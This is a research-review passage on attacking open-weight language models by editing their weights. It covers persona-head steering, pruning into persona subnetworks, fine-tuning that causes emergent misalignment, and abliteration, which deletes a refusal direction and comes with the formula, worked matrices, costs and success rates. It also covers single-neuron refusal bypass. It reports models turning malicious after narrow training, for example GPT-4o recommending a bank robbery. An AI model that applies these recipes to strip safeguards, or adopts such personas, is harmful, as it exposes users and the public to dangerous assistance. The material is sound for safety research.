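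Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and $\hat k_i$ makes the edit act mainly on inputs for which the component already writes along $v$. The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on $g_i$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's average output:

$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\,0)}{c}.$$

The constants $\tau$ and $c$ control how many components change and by how much. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, a head with a similarity of 0.5 would get a strength of 0.3, a head at −0.5 would get −0.3, and a head at 0.1 would not change. The calculation takes one step and needs no training.

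Sun and colleagues used the method to make models refuse more jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusal), prefer true answers and reason more briefly. On safety, it beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% when the two performed equally well on mathematics, coding and commonsense questions. The best edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while shortening the reasoning required editing neurons across many layers. The researchers warn that people could also use the method to remove safeguards or amplify biases, and could redistribute edited models without a clear record of their origin.

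They did not try to create a malicious persona, and their formula gives a reason to expect difficulty. Substituting the expression for $\hat k_i$ into the edit gives

$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v\rVert}\,\hat v\hat v^{\top}W_i,$$

which is the amplification edit again, with a separate strength for each component. That suits refusal, because the models already refuse many harmful requests and the edit only has to strengthen what they do. A head that writes along the evil vector only when a prompt asks for an evil character would still do little on an ordinary question.

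The right vector may also be hard to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which mapped 53 traits in open-weight models, found that evil was an ordinary persona direction in one model but acted more like a safety policy in another. In the second model, the standard contrast between two sets of prompts was not enough to recover it. Even with a good vector, steering the three persona heads gave only low evil scores while the text stayed coherent.

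No published work appears to have implanted a lasting malicious persona by editing only the located persona heads. *Steering at the Source* reports changing the heads only while the model is running. Searches of preprints turn up no later attempt, but one may have been published elsewhere or kept private.

### Keeping only the weights a persona uses

Another approach removes weights instead of adding a vector. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, ran models on small sets of text written in a given persona and measured how active each input to each weight matrix was. They scored the weight $w_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, by

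$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot A_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the average absolute activity of input $j$ on the persona's text. For each output, they kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. Suppose an output has weights of 0.5, −2 and 1, and the average activities of its inputs are 4, 0.4 and 1.5. The scores are 2, 0.8 and 1.5, so keeping two weights means dropping the −2, which is the largest of the three but hardly matters for this persona.

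For opposing personas, such as one that seeks power and one that rejects it, a contrastive version favours weights whose inputs differ most between the two sets of text. Neither version needs training or much data. Increasing the samples from 20 to 100 raised accuracy on a role-playing test by only about three to five percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether the pruned models preferred answers that fitted the persona. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B, using the best of four pruning variants in each column:

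| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona described in the prompt | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
| Pruned model | 60.5% | 69.5% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 69.5% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

Pruning beat prompting on all three traits but fell short of fine-tuning. Power-seeking, the trait closest to a malicious persona, scored 60.5%. Each question offered two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and this result suggests a tendency more than a firm trait. On a questionnaire for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, the better pruning method produced the intended type in 75% of cases after removing 60% of the weights. The other method's success rate fell from 69% to 44% when the share of weights removed rose from 40% to 60%.

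In Ye and colleagues' results, pruning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 67.5% to 65.3%. That drop of 2.2 percentage points is larger than the 1.6% they report as the maximum loss in general performance. MMLU accuracy fell from 37.8% to 36.2%, but the test is a weak measure of the damage because the unpruned model scored only 12.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

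These subnetworks aren't small either. Each mask records which weights to keep, and the masks for opposite personality types differed in about 1% of their entries, or over 100 million weights in a 13-billion-parameter model. The differences were larger in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. Restoring one matrix at a time had little effect in most attention layers, but restoring some feed-forward matrices brought back much of the model's original personality. These results fit the earlier evidence for persona neurons better than they fit a circuit of three attention heads.

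The study applied its masks while the model ran and did not change the stored weights. Someone could save the masked model, since masking a weight sets it to zero. But a persona shipped this way would be among the easiest to notice, because at 60% pruning most entries in the file's linear layers would be zeros, and anyone who opened the file could see them without a reference checkpoint.

### Training a malicious persona

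An attacker can instead train the persona into the model. Researchers accidentally discovered one way this happens, called emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to general malice, as described earlier for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples of wrong advice for each field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After the car-maintenance training, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

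Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. A malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then affects everything else the model writes. The features they found support this account, since one activates on the speech of morally questionable characters and several others activate on sarcasm. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning with a program that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, this is further evidence that the persona was already in the model.

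A partial replication on open-weight models gave similar results. After training on bad medical advice, features for fictional villains, cruelty and psychological manipulation grew stronger in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing ten features from one layer of each model made malicious answers much less common but did not eliminate them. Many of these features also grew stronger, though less so, after training on good medical advice, so a stronger feature on its own doesn't prove that a model has turned malicious.

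Training can be localized too. Wang and colleagues describe earlier experiments on emergent misalignment with adapters as small as a single rank-one change to one matrix. Such a change to a 3,584-by-3,584 matrix, like the attention output projection in Qwen2.5-7B, has 7,168 trained numbers, far fewer than the 1.4 million in the three persona heads' slices. So a very small edit can produce a malicious persona, but an attacker can find that edit by training, without first locating a circuit.

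Someone who wants a model to have a particular character can train it directly rather than rely on side effects. Researchers have trained pairs of adapters to raise and lower each of the Big Five traits in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, all ten adapters shifted the trait they targeted, usually with little loss of ability at moderate strength. Multiplying an adapter by a larger number strengthened its effect, a negative number reversed it, and adding two adapters combined their effects. Even rank-one adapters worked well. An adapter that lowered agreeableness also made the model comply with more harmful requests. However, the control was imprecise. An adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged still made the model apologise more often for mistakes it hadn't made.

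An adapter is easy to distribute because it can be merged into the model's weights $W$. Multiplying its matrices gives a change $\Delta W$, and saving $W + \Delta W$ produces an ordinary checkpoint of the original size and shape that needs no special software.

The two routes can also be combined. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on 6,000 prompts. It added the average difference to the original model's activations while that model ran. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, and did so more often overall than the trained model. It also inserted less irrelevant code. Stronger steering increased the effect up to a point, after which the text became incoherent.

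Those tests used harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model took on a malicious character or only stopped refusing. Cao and colleagues also steered only the prompt and the beginning of each answer, whereas a vector stored in a bias would act on every token. Because they had to train a harmful model to obtain the vector, the method saves an attacker no work compared with releasing that model.

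### Which route is easier

For now, training is the easier way to implant a malicious persona, largely because it is cheap. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training one misaligned adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre processor, which costs about 30 cents to $2.50 at the rental prices given earlier. A direct edit needs only enough computing to run the model on some prompts and change the file, but that saves at most a couple of dollars.

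A direct edit has a clearer advantage in needing less data than training. Extracting a persona vector takes only a description of the trait, so nobody has to write examples of the behaviour. Training may not need many examples, though. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 to make sycophantic versions of models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and about 1,000 to make models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored.

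Editing weights directly takes more skill than training. An attacker has to find a vector that works in the chosen model, turn it into parameters, and check that the edited model still writes sensibly. There is no published recipe for doing this with a malicious persona. Training follows a standard procedure with public tools, and the attacker can choose examples without knowing which components the training will change.

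Training can also produce a malicious persona without ruining the model's text, which nobody has yet shown for a saved edit to the persona heads. In earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues describe, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The 40% figure isn't directly comparable with the evil scores from steering the heads, because the tests and scales differ.

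Neither kind of change is sure to last if the recipient trains the model further. Glass and colleagues wrote a preference for short answers into five models, which cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. After further training on general questions and answers, three models kept the full effect, one lost most of it and one lost all of it. A trained persona can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o.

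Even if later training removes the persona, a comparison with the reference checkpoint could still reveal the edit. Across all their experiments, including ones on refusal, Glass and colleagues found that later training reversed less than 1% of the weight change, even where the old behaviour had returned. An edit to three heads in one layer would alter a single stored matrix, while a typical adapter alters matrices throughout the network. The smaller edit isn't necessarily less suspicious, since legitimate fine-tuning also tends to change many matrices and a lone altered one might attract attention.

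The model's behaviour is more likely to give the attack away. An always-on persona affects ordinary conversations, and operators would soon stop using a customer-service model that recommends robbing a bank. Strong steering makes the persona more obvious, and steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character. A milder trait, such as excessive agreement or a slight bias towards bad financial advice, could go unnoticed for much longer, and sycophancy is also among the easiest traits to train. To keep an openly malicious persona from being noticed in everyday use, a supplier would have to hide it behind a trigger, as the SteerEdit method does with a direction, which would make the attack a backdoor.

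## Removing refusal by deleting one direction from the weights

Removing refusal is easier than implanting a malicious persona, because the attacker only has to delete something the model already produces rather than make it produce something it normally doesn't. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that deleting one direction was enough to suppress refusal in 13 open-weight chat models.

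The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At many points in each network, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. From the resulting directions, they chose the one that best stopped refusal when removed and best caused it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, and removing the direction at run time sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be harmful.

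These tests show that the direction controls refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

### Deleting a direction from a matrix

An attacker can make the removal permanent by editing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. The published formula is

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The product $r^{\top}W$ measures how much of each column of $W$ lies along $r$. Multiplying it by $r$ gives the part to subtract. This is the removal edit that Glass and colleagues wrote out for steering, with the fraction $a$ set to 1.

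As an example, take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a matrix that doubles the first number of its input and leaves the second unchanged:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r\,r^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.48 \\ 0.96 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.48 \\ -0.96 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

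For the input (1, 1), the original matrix produces (2, 1), which has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along $r$. The edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The rest of the output survives, since (2, 1) is exactly $2r$ plus (0.8, −0.6). The component is zero for every other input as well, because $r^{\top}r = 1$ and therefore

$$r^{\top}W' = r^{\top}W - (r^{\top}r)\,r^{\top}W = 0.$$

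If the attacker edits the token embedding table, every output projection and any output biases, each token's vector starts with no component along $r$ and never gains one. The edited checkpoint then gives the same answers as the original would if software removed $r$ at every step. Any matrix the attacker misses can add the direction back.

Arditi and colleagues estimate that such an edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with up to $200 for the earlier fine-tuning of a model that size.

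The researchers also tested the edited checkpoints on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks. The edited Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of them. The edited Llama-2 models did so for only 4% to 23% with their default system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that here includes safety rules. Without it, they did so for 61% to 80%. Users with their own copies can leave out the system prompt, but people who receive a checkpoint from a supplier may well keep it.

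### One direction, several, or a cone

Removing one direction can suppress refusal even if refusal involves more than one direction. A model might have several refusal signals and refuse whenever any of them is strong. If two signals lay along (1, 0) and (0, 1), deleting (1, 0) would leave the other one working. The directions that cause refusal could also form a cone, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few vectors where no weight is negative. In a cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1), both vectors and mixtures such as (2, 1) would cause refusal.

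Young reviews evidence that refusal depends on a single direction and evidence that it depends on several. Wollschläger and colleagues trained vectors to control refusal and found cones of such vectors with several dimensions. They also found that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. Piras and colleagues reported that removing several directions suppressed refusal better than removing one. But Wang and colleagues found that refusal could be steered along a single dimension. Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction in Llama-3-8B, along with smaller ones that adjusted its effect, such as one for role-play.

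Joad and colleagues found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal, yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the directions differed mainly in how the model refused. The results above might therefore be consistent, because many directions may be able to cause or shape refusal even though an attacker needs to remove only one to suppress most of it.

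Shi and colleagues tested this on GLM-5.3-Flash, the model of about 320 billion parameters described earlier. On 150 requests from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 99.3% to 32.0%. Also removing the direction along which harmful prompts varied most lowered it to 30.7%, while removing a random second direction instead lowered it to 25.3%. Since the random direction lowered refusal more, the extra reduction was probably noise. Removing only a random direction left refusal at 98.7%, so deleting an arbitrary direction doesn't work, although a single random draw is a limited check.

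Results from Young also suggest that the way an edit is made can matter more than how many directions it removes. One edit removed four directions. Another removed a single direction, after taking out the part it shared with the average harmless prompt, and kept the rows of each matrix at their original length. The single-direction edit left less refusal in seven of ten models. However, Young's version of the four-direction method differed from the published one and may have been weaker.

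Whether the deletion works also depends on the prompts used to find the direction. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) compared two kinds of harmless prompt on a Qwen model with two billion parameters. When the harmless prompts were about subjects unrelated to the harmful ones, removing the resulting directions stopped the model from refusing any of the ten test requests. Matching the subjects should have isolated refusal better, but the model then still refused at least nine of the ten.

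Petrov says the edit had little effect because matching the subjects made the difference between the averages about ten times shorter. But the standard formula scales the direction to length one, so the original length shouldn't matter, although a short difference could be harder to measure accurately. The effective direction may instead partly represent harmful subject matter, so that removing it stops the model from recognising a request as harmful. The test used ten prompts on one small model, which isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

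### Older and newer models

If safety training now spreads refusal over more directions, deleting one should work less well on newer models. The developer of a rival method says this has happened. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In each pair, one model came out 9 to 23 months after the other.

Each model received three kinds of direction-based edit (four in the smallest pair) and an edit by the rival method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which doesn't look for a refusal direction. ARA adjusts each matrix so that its outputs on harmless prompts stay the same and its outputs on harmful prompts become more like them.

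For every edit, an automated search tried 100 versions. It kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that hardly changed the model's predictions for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts. An automatic classifier called WildGuard then judged the edited models' answers to 972 harmful prompts, nearly all of them new to the search. The table gives the share of these prompts that the older and newer models refused:

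| Older and newer release | Unedited | Direction-based edits (average) | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
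| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

After direction-based edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below to 37 points above those of their older counterparts. After ARA, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Refusal was therefore not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models. In the Mistral pair, direction-based edits removed more refusal from the newer model, which started 18 points higher than the older one and ended at about the same level.

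The OLMo pair gives the best support for the claim that newer models resist these edits. The two unedited models refused almost equally often, but the newer one kept 37 points more refusal after direction-based edits. This was the only such difference between releases that exceeded the variation between repeated searches under both statistical models Young used. Repeating the searches on the smallest pair with a different random start changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2.

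The choice of test prompts also affected the results. In the Gemma pair, the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on 200 requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on the other 772 prompts. A different mix of prompts could have reversed the result for that pair.

Someone who tried only one edit could easily misjudge how hard it is to remove a model's refusals. After the simplest direction-based edit, Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of harmful prompts, slightly more than before. ARA reduced its refusals to 0.6%.

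The study also held the attacker's effort fixed. When Young tested abliterated checkpoints that other people had published, some refused much less than the study's own. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and a public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both public versions' average scores on tests of other abilities were within one point of the original models' scores. The refusal that remained after Young's searches therefore offers little protection against somebody willing to keep trying.

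The search is also cheap to run. On one H200 processor, a direction-based search for a model with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes, which costs about 30 to 60 cents at the rental prices given earlier. An ARA search took 81 minutes, which costs about $1.30 to $2.70.

### One direction written by the whole network

The models in these comparisons were much smaller than GLM-5.3-Flash, which also has a mixture-of-experts design. Shi and colleagues asked which of its weights an attacker would have to reach. The earlier figures for single groups of components belong to a test of every combination of three groups, which started from a refusal rate of 0.949:

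| Components from which they removed the direction | Fall in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.039 |
| Ordinary and shared feed-forward blocks | 0.016 |
| Experts | 0.148 |
| Attention + ordinary and shared blocks | 0.066 |
| Ordinary and shared blocks + experts | 0.295 |
| Attention + experts | 0.541 |
| All three | 0.776 |

The effects of the three groups add up to 0.203, far less than the 0.776 from removing the direction everywhere. A threshold would produce this kind of pattern. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever the component along $r$ is at least 1, and that attention contributes 1, the ordinary and shared blocks 0.5, and the experts 1.5, for a total of 3. Removing any one group's contribution leaves at least 1.5, so the model still refuses, but removing those of attention and the experts together leaves 0.5, and the model complies. If the total varied from prompt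 to prompt, the refusal rate would fall gradually as more contributions were removed.

Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there is at least one other. Young cites evidence that later layers can partly compensate for a removed component. If so, the rest of the network could restore refusal after a partial edit.

The same pattern explains why the conventional recipe failed on this model. The recipe edited attention and the ordinary and shared blocks but not the experts. A defender who checked only those weights would also miss the experts, and would cover only 0.7% of the matrices that write to the residual stream while the model answers.

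GLM-5.3-Flash has another feature that might have protected it. It carries four residual streams in parallel and mixes them between layers. But the mixing only multiplies whole streams by numbers and adds them together. If two streams $h_1$ and $h_2$ have no component along $r$, then neither does any mixture of them:

$$r^{\top}(a h_1 + b h_2) = a\,r^{\top}h_1 + b\,r^{\top}h_2 = 0.$$

Editing every matrix that writes to the streams therefore removes the direction from all four. It also worked better than removing the direction at the end of each layer. The model refused 17.4% of the same 253 prompts when its components couldn't write the direction, compared with 26.5% under end-of-layer removal. One likely reason is that the feed-forward block can read what attention has just written before the layer ends.

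Saving the edit in the weights was slightly less effective than removing the direction while the model ran. The model stores most of its weights as 8-bit numbers, and rounding the edited weights to that format put back a little of the direction. In one check, the saved checkpoint refused 9.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 3.1% for the runtime edit.

Refusal in GLM-5.3-Flash is thus mostly low-dimensional but not localized. This is very different from the account in which three attention heads set a persona, and it means an attack on refusal doesn't need to target a small circuit.

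Refusal may come from fewer places in small models. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. When they added a specially constructed string to harmful requests, the model stopped refusing. The heads attended to the string instead of the request and wrote much less along the direction. They didn't test whether switching off those heads alone would also stop the model from refusing. Other researchers have looked for a more concentrated source among individual neurons.

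### The refusal that remains

Shi and colleagues, whose company publishes the edited GLM-5.3-Flash, tested that checkpoint on seven sets of harmful requests. Across the sets, the edit lowered the refusal rate by 41 to 89 percentage points, leaving it between 8% and 48%. Of 799 requests with a usable verdict for both models, the original refused 546 that the edited version did not, and the reverse happened for only two. The original also wrongly refused 6 of 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while the edited version refused none.

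After the edit, the model still refused requests on some subjects much more often than on others. On StrongREJECT, it refused 62% of requests involving violence, 50% of those involving sexual content and 48% of those involving hate or harassment, but only 21% of those about non-violent crime and 15% of those about illegal goods and services. On HarmBench, it refused 3 of 19 requests about chemical and biological harm and none of 31 about cybercrime. These groups are small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the results give little reason to expect the edited model to refuse to help with cyberattacks.

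The researchers tried to remove this remaining refusal with up to twelve directions at once, which they estimated from violent, sexual and hateful requests alone. The unedited model refused 98.6% of 73 test prompts on these subjects. After the edits, it still refused between 20% and 47%, and removing more directions didn't reliably lower the rate. The lowest refusal rates may overstate the attack's success, because the length limit cut off more answers when more directions were removed (20.5% with ten directions, compared with 2.7% with one).

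The researchers removed the directions from every component that writes to the residual stream, and did so while the model ran, so neither missed components nor rounding can explain the remaining refusal. The model may represent these kinds of refusal in a way that no small set of directions captures, but nobody has shown what that representation is. The pattern may also be specific to this model, since Young found that the edited Gemma-4-31B still refused malicious-code requests far more often than the older Gemma did.

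### The cost to other abilities

Removing refusal is less useful to an attacker if the edit also damages the model's reasoning. In the original study, Arditi and colleagues found that most edited models scored about the same as before on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. But the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The researchers point out that this test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

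Later comparisons found larger losses in some cases. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) evaluated four public tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across the three models with complete scores for three of the tools, the two tools that edit a model in a single pass changed accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by an average of less than 0.3 percentage points. The third tool, which searches through many versions of the edit, lowered accuracy by an average of 7.8 points. Most of that loss came from Yi-1.5-9B, whose accuracy fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. One of the single-pass tools left the same model at 72.4%.

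Young reports the remaining refusal only for the tool that searches. The single-pass edits may have done less damage partly because they removed less refusal. The comparison therefore can't show which tool makes the better trade-off, and it is only tentative evidence that removing refusal need not harm mathematics.

In the 2026 comparison, Young measured both. Across the 42 edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Scores on individual tests could fall much further. One ARA edit lowered OLMo-2-32B's score on a programming test by 13.2 points. An attempt to remove more of Gemma-4-31B's remaining refusal lowered it by another 20 points, but brought the model's average score 21.4 points below the original's. Its score on one programming test fell by 53 points.

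To prevent such damage, the searches limited how much an edit could change the first token of an answer. This was a poor safeguard because the size of that change did not correlate with the loss of ability. The change measured across whole answers predicted the loss better. An attacker who relies on the tool's own score could therefore release a badly damaged model without noticing, though ordinary tests would reveal the damage.

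Shi and colleagues found no measurable loss even in the largest model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The edited version scored within one percentage point of the original on four tests. However, they used only a few hundred questions per test, and their MMLU results don't rule out a loss of up to 3.7 points.

Models that reason at length before answering may be harder to edit cleanly. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five final answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed from the same chain, so the reasoning must often determine whether the model refuses.

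The researchers then restarted the models from different points in the chain. In a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused or complied. Two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results, one almost always to refusal and the other almost always to compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually.

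Removing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than it does in models that answer immediately. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that one direction doesn't separate refusal from other abilities as cleanly in reasoning models.

That result limits what we can conclude from the two 2026 studies, because Young switched reasoning off and Shi and colleagues set it to low. Neither study shows how well the edited models would work when reasoning at length. Many current models can do this, and people who want help with difficult tasks will usually want them to.

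### Counting refusals

A refusal rate depends on how researchers identify refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this, but they also used a separate classifier for harmful content because an answer without those phrases may still be useless or incoherent.

Searching answers for refusal phrases can overstate how often a model refuses. In 2025, Young applied both a phrase list and a trained classifier to 900 answers from six abliterated models. The share of answers classed as non-refusals was 72.2% with the phrase list and 95.7% with the classifier. Many answers included a warning that the activity was illegal or unethical and then helped anyway. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 50% with the phrase list and 100% with the classifier.

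Searching for standard refusal phrases can also undercount refusals. When Shi and colleagues checked only the start of each answer for such phrases, they missed sympathetic refusals, such as a reply to a request about self-harm that expresses concern and suggests seeking help. On StrongREJECT, this method gave the edited model a refusal rate of 27.3%, compared with 38.0% when a language model judged the answers. The paper's main results use the language model's judgments.

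In the 2026 comparison, Young found errors in both directions. Averaged over the 42 edited models, refusal rates from a phrase search of the first 100 tokens differed from WildGuard's by only half a percentage point, but the difference for individual models averaged 7 points. A search of whole answers counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because long answers often end with warnings.

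Editing a model also made the phrase search less reliable. Its agreement with WildGuard fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.39 for the edited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Automated tools often use phrase counts to choose which edit to keep, so they may keep one that only changes the wording of refusals.

A classifier is also an imperfect standard. Young reports that WildGuard agreed with human judgements at 0.61 on the same scale in an earlier study, and that nobody has compared its judgements with people's on answers from edited models. Young also used a second language model as a judge. It agreed with WildGuard at 0.82, but two automatic judges can make the same mistakes.

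Even an accurate refusal rate overstates what an attacker gains, because a model can comply and still be unhelpful. In the four main pairs, another classifier rated about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 46% to 50%.

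### A routine attack before anyone found the persona heads

People were removing refusal this way before *Steering at the Source* reported the three persona heads in 2026. Arditi and colleagues released their code in 2024, and other programmers published tools the same year. By the end of 2025, Young had compared four of these tools. One chose its own settings and worked on all 16 models tested. The others worked on between 5 and 11, though Young didn't try every tool on every model. One of the single-pass tools needed about two minutes per model.

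Published results don't include a reliable count of the abliterated models on public repositories, but Young's 2026 comparison gives some idea of how widely available they are. Somebody else had already published a version without refusal for nine of its ten original models, all but OLMo-2-32B. Young then published most of the study's own edited models, including some based on OLMo-2-32B.

Many users therefore don't need to edit anything, and knowing which heads carry a persona would save them no work. That knowledge could help an attacker only if refusal depended on as few parts of the model as the persona does. Editing those parts might then also work against models that developers have trained to keep refusing after their refusal direction is deleted.

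## Refusal neurons, and whether persona and refusal share parts

Three studies from 2026 trace refusal to a tiny fraction of a model's feed-forward neurons, but they disagree about what those neurons do. One group changed a single neuron and got answers to more than nine in ten harmful requests. Another group switched off 50 neurons in one of the same models, and the model changed the wording of its refusals but almost never complied.

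### Changing a single neuron

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, studied seven chat models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, they measured each neuron's average activity and estimated how a small change in it would affect the odds of a standard refusal. They scored neuron $i$ by

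$$\text{score}_i = G_i\,(a_i^{\text{harmless}} - a_i^{\text{harmful}}),$$

where the $a_i$ are its average activities on the two sets of prompts, and $G_i$ is positive if raising the neuron's activity makes refusal less likely. The score estimates how much refusal would weaken if the neuron responded to harmful prompts as it does to harmless ones. For example, a neuron with $G_i = 0.1$ that averages −4 on harmful prompts and −0.2 on harmless ones scores 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.38. If it averaged −4 on both, it would score 0.

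The researchers took the five top-scoring neurons in each model and held each one at a range of constant values while the model ran. They kept the neuron and value that worked best on 191 HarmBench requests, then tested that choice on 100 new requests from JailbreakBench, a similar collection. Anthropic's Claude judged whether each answer was coherent and not a refusal. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, separately judged whether it was unsafe. The table gives averages over the seven models, with changes in ability in percentage points:

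| Change to the model | Success (Claude) | Success (Llama Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron held constant | 91.7% | 91.9% | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron adjusted to each prompt | 90.4% | 90.1% | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Directional ablation | 93.1% | 91.6% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Changing one neuron worked about as well as removing the refusal direction throughout the network. Holding the neuron at a constant value lowered Llama-3.1-70B's MMLU score by 18 points, but most of that loss disappeared when the size of the change depended on how strongly the neuron responded to the prompt.

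Kazemi and colleagues conclude that individual neurons control refusal, but the size of their intervention makes that conclusion less certain. They flipped the sign of the neuron's activation and set it to between about 3 and 35 times its usual size on harmful prompts, rather than just silencing it. Holding a neuron with output vector $w_i$ at $m$ adds the constant vector $m w_i$ to the residual stream on every token, which is activation steering with a vector taken from one neuron. The result shows that this vector can override refusal, but not that the model normally needs the neuron to refuse.

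Other results do suggest that the neurons have some natural role. They are active on harmful prompts and nearly inactive on harmless ones, and in Llama-3.1-8B the neuron's activity alone identified harmful prompts almost as well as Llama Guard 3. In two of the seven models, the chosen neuron's output vector was also the closest in its layer to the refusal direction, but even in those two the cosine similarities were only 0.17 and 0.19, which is well above chance but far from full alignment.

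In Qwen3-14B, changing any one of three neurons was enough to stop refusal on the validation prompts. If the neurons were independent sources of refusal, changing one should have left the other two working. Either refusal needs all three, or a large enough change to any one overrides the other two.

### Fifty neurons that choose the wording

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, selected neurons by their effect on the first word of an answer. They measured the gap between the scores a model gives to refusing openings, such as "Sorry", and to compliant ones, such as "Sure". They then ran each harmful prompt as written and with its key words misspelled, which disrupts the model's recognition of them. A neuron's importance was

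$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n,$$

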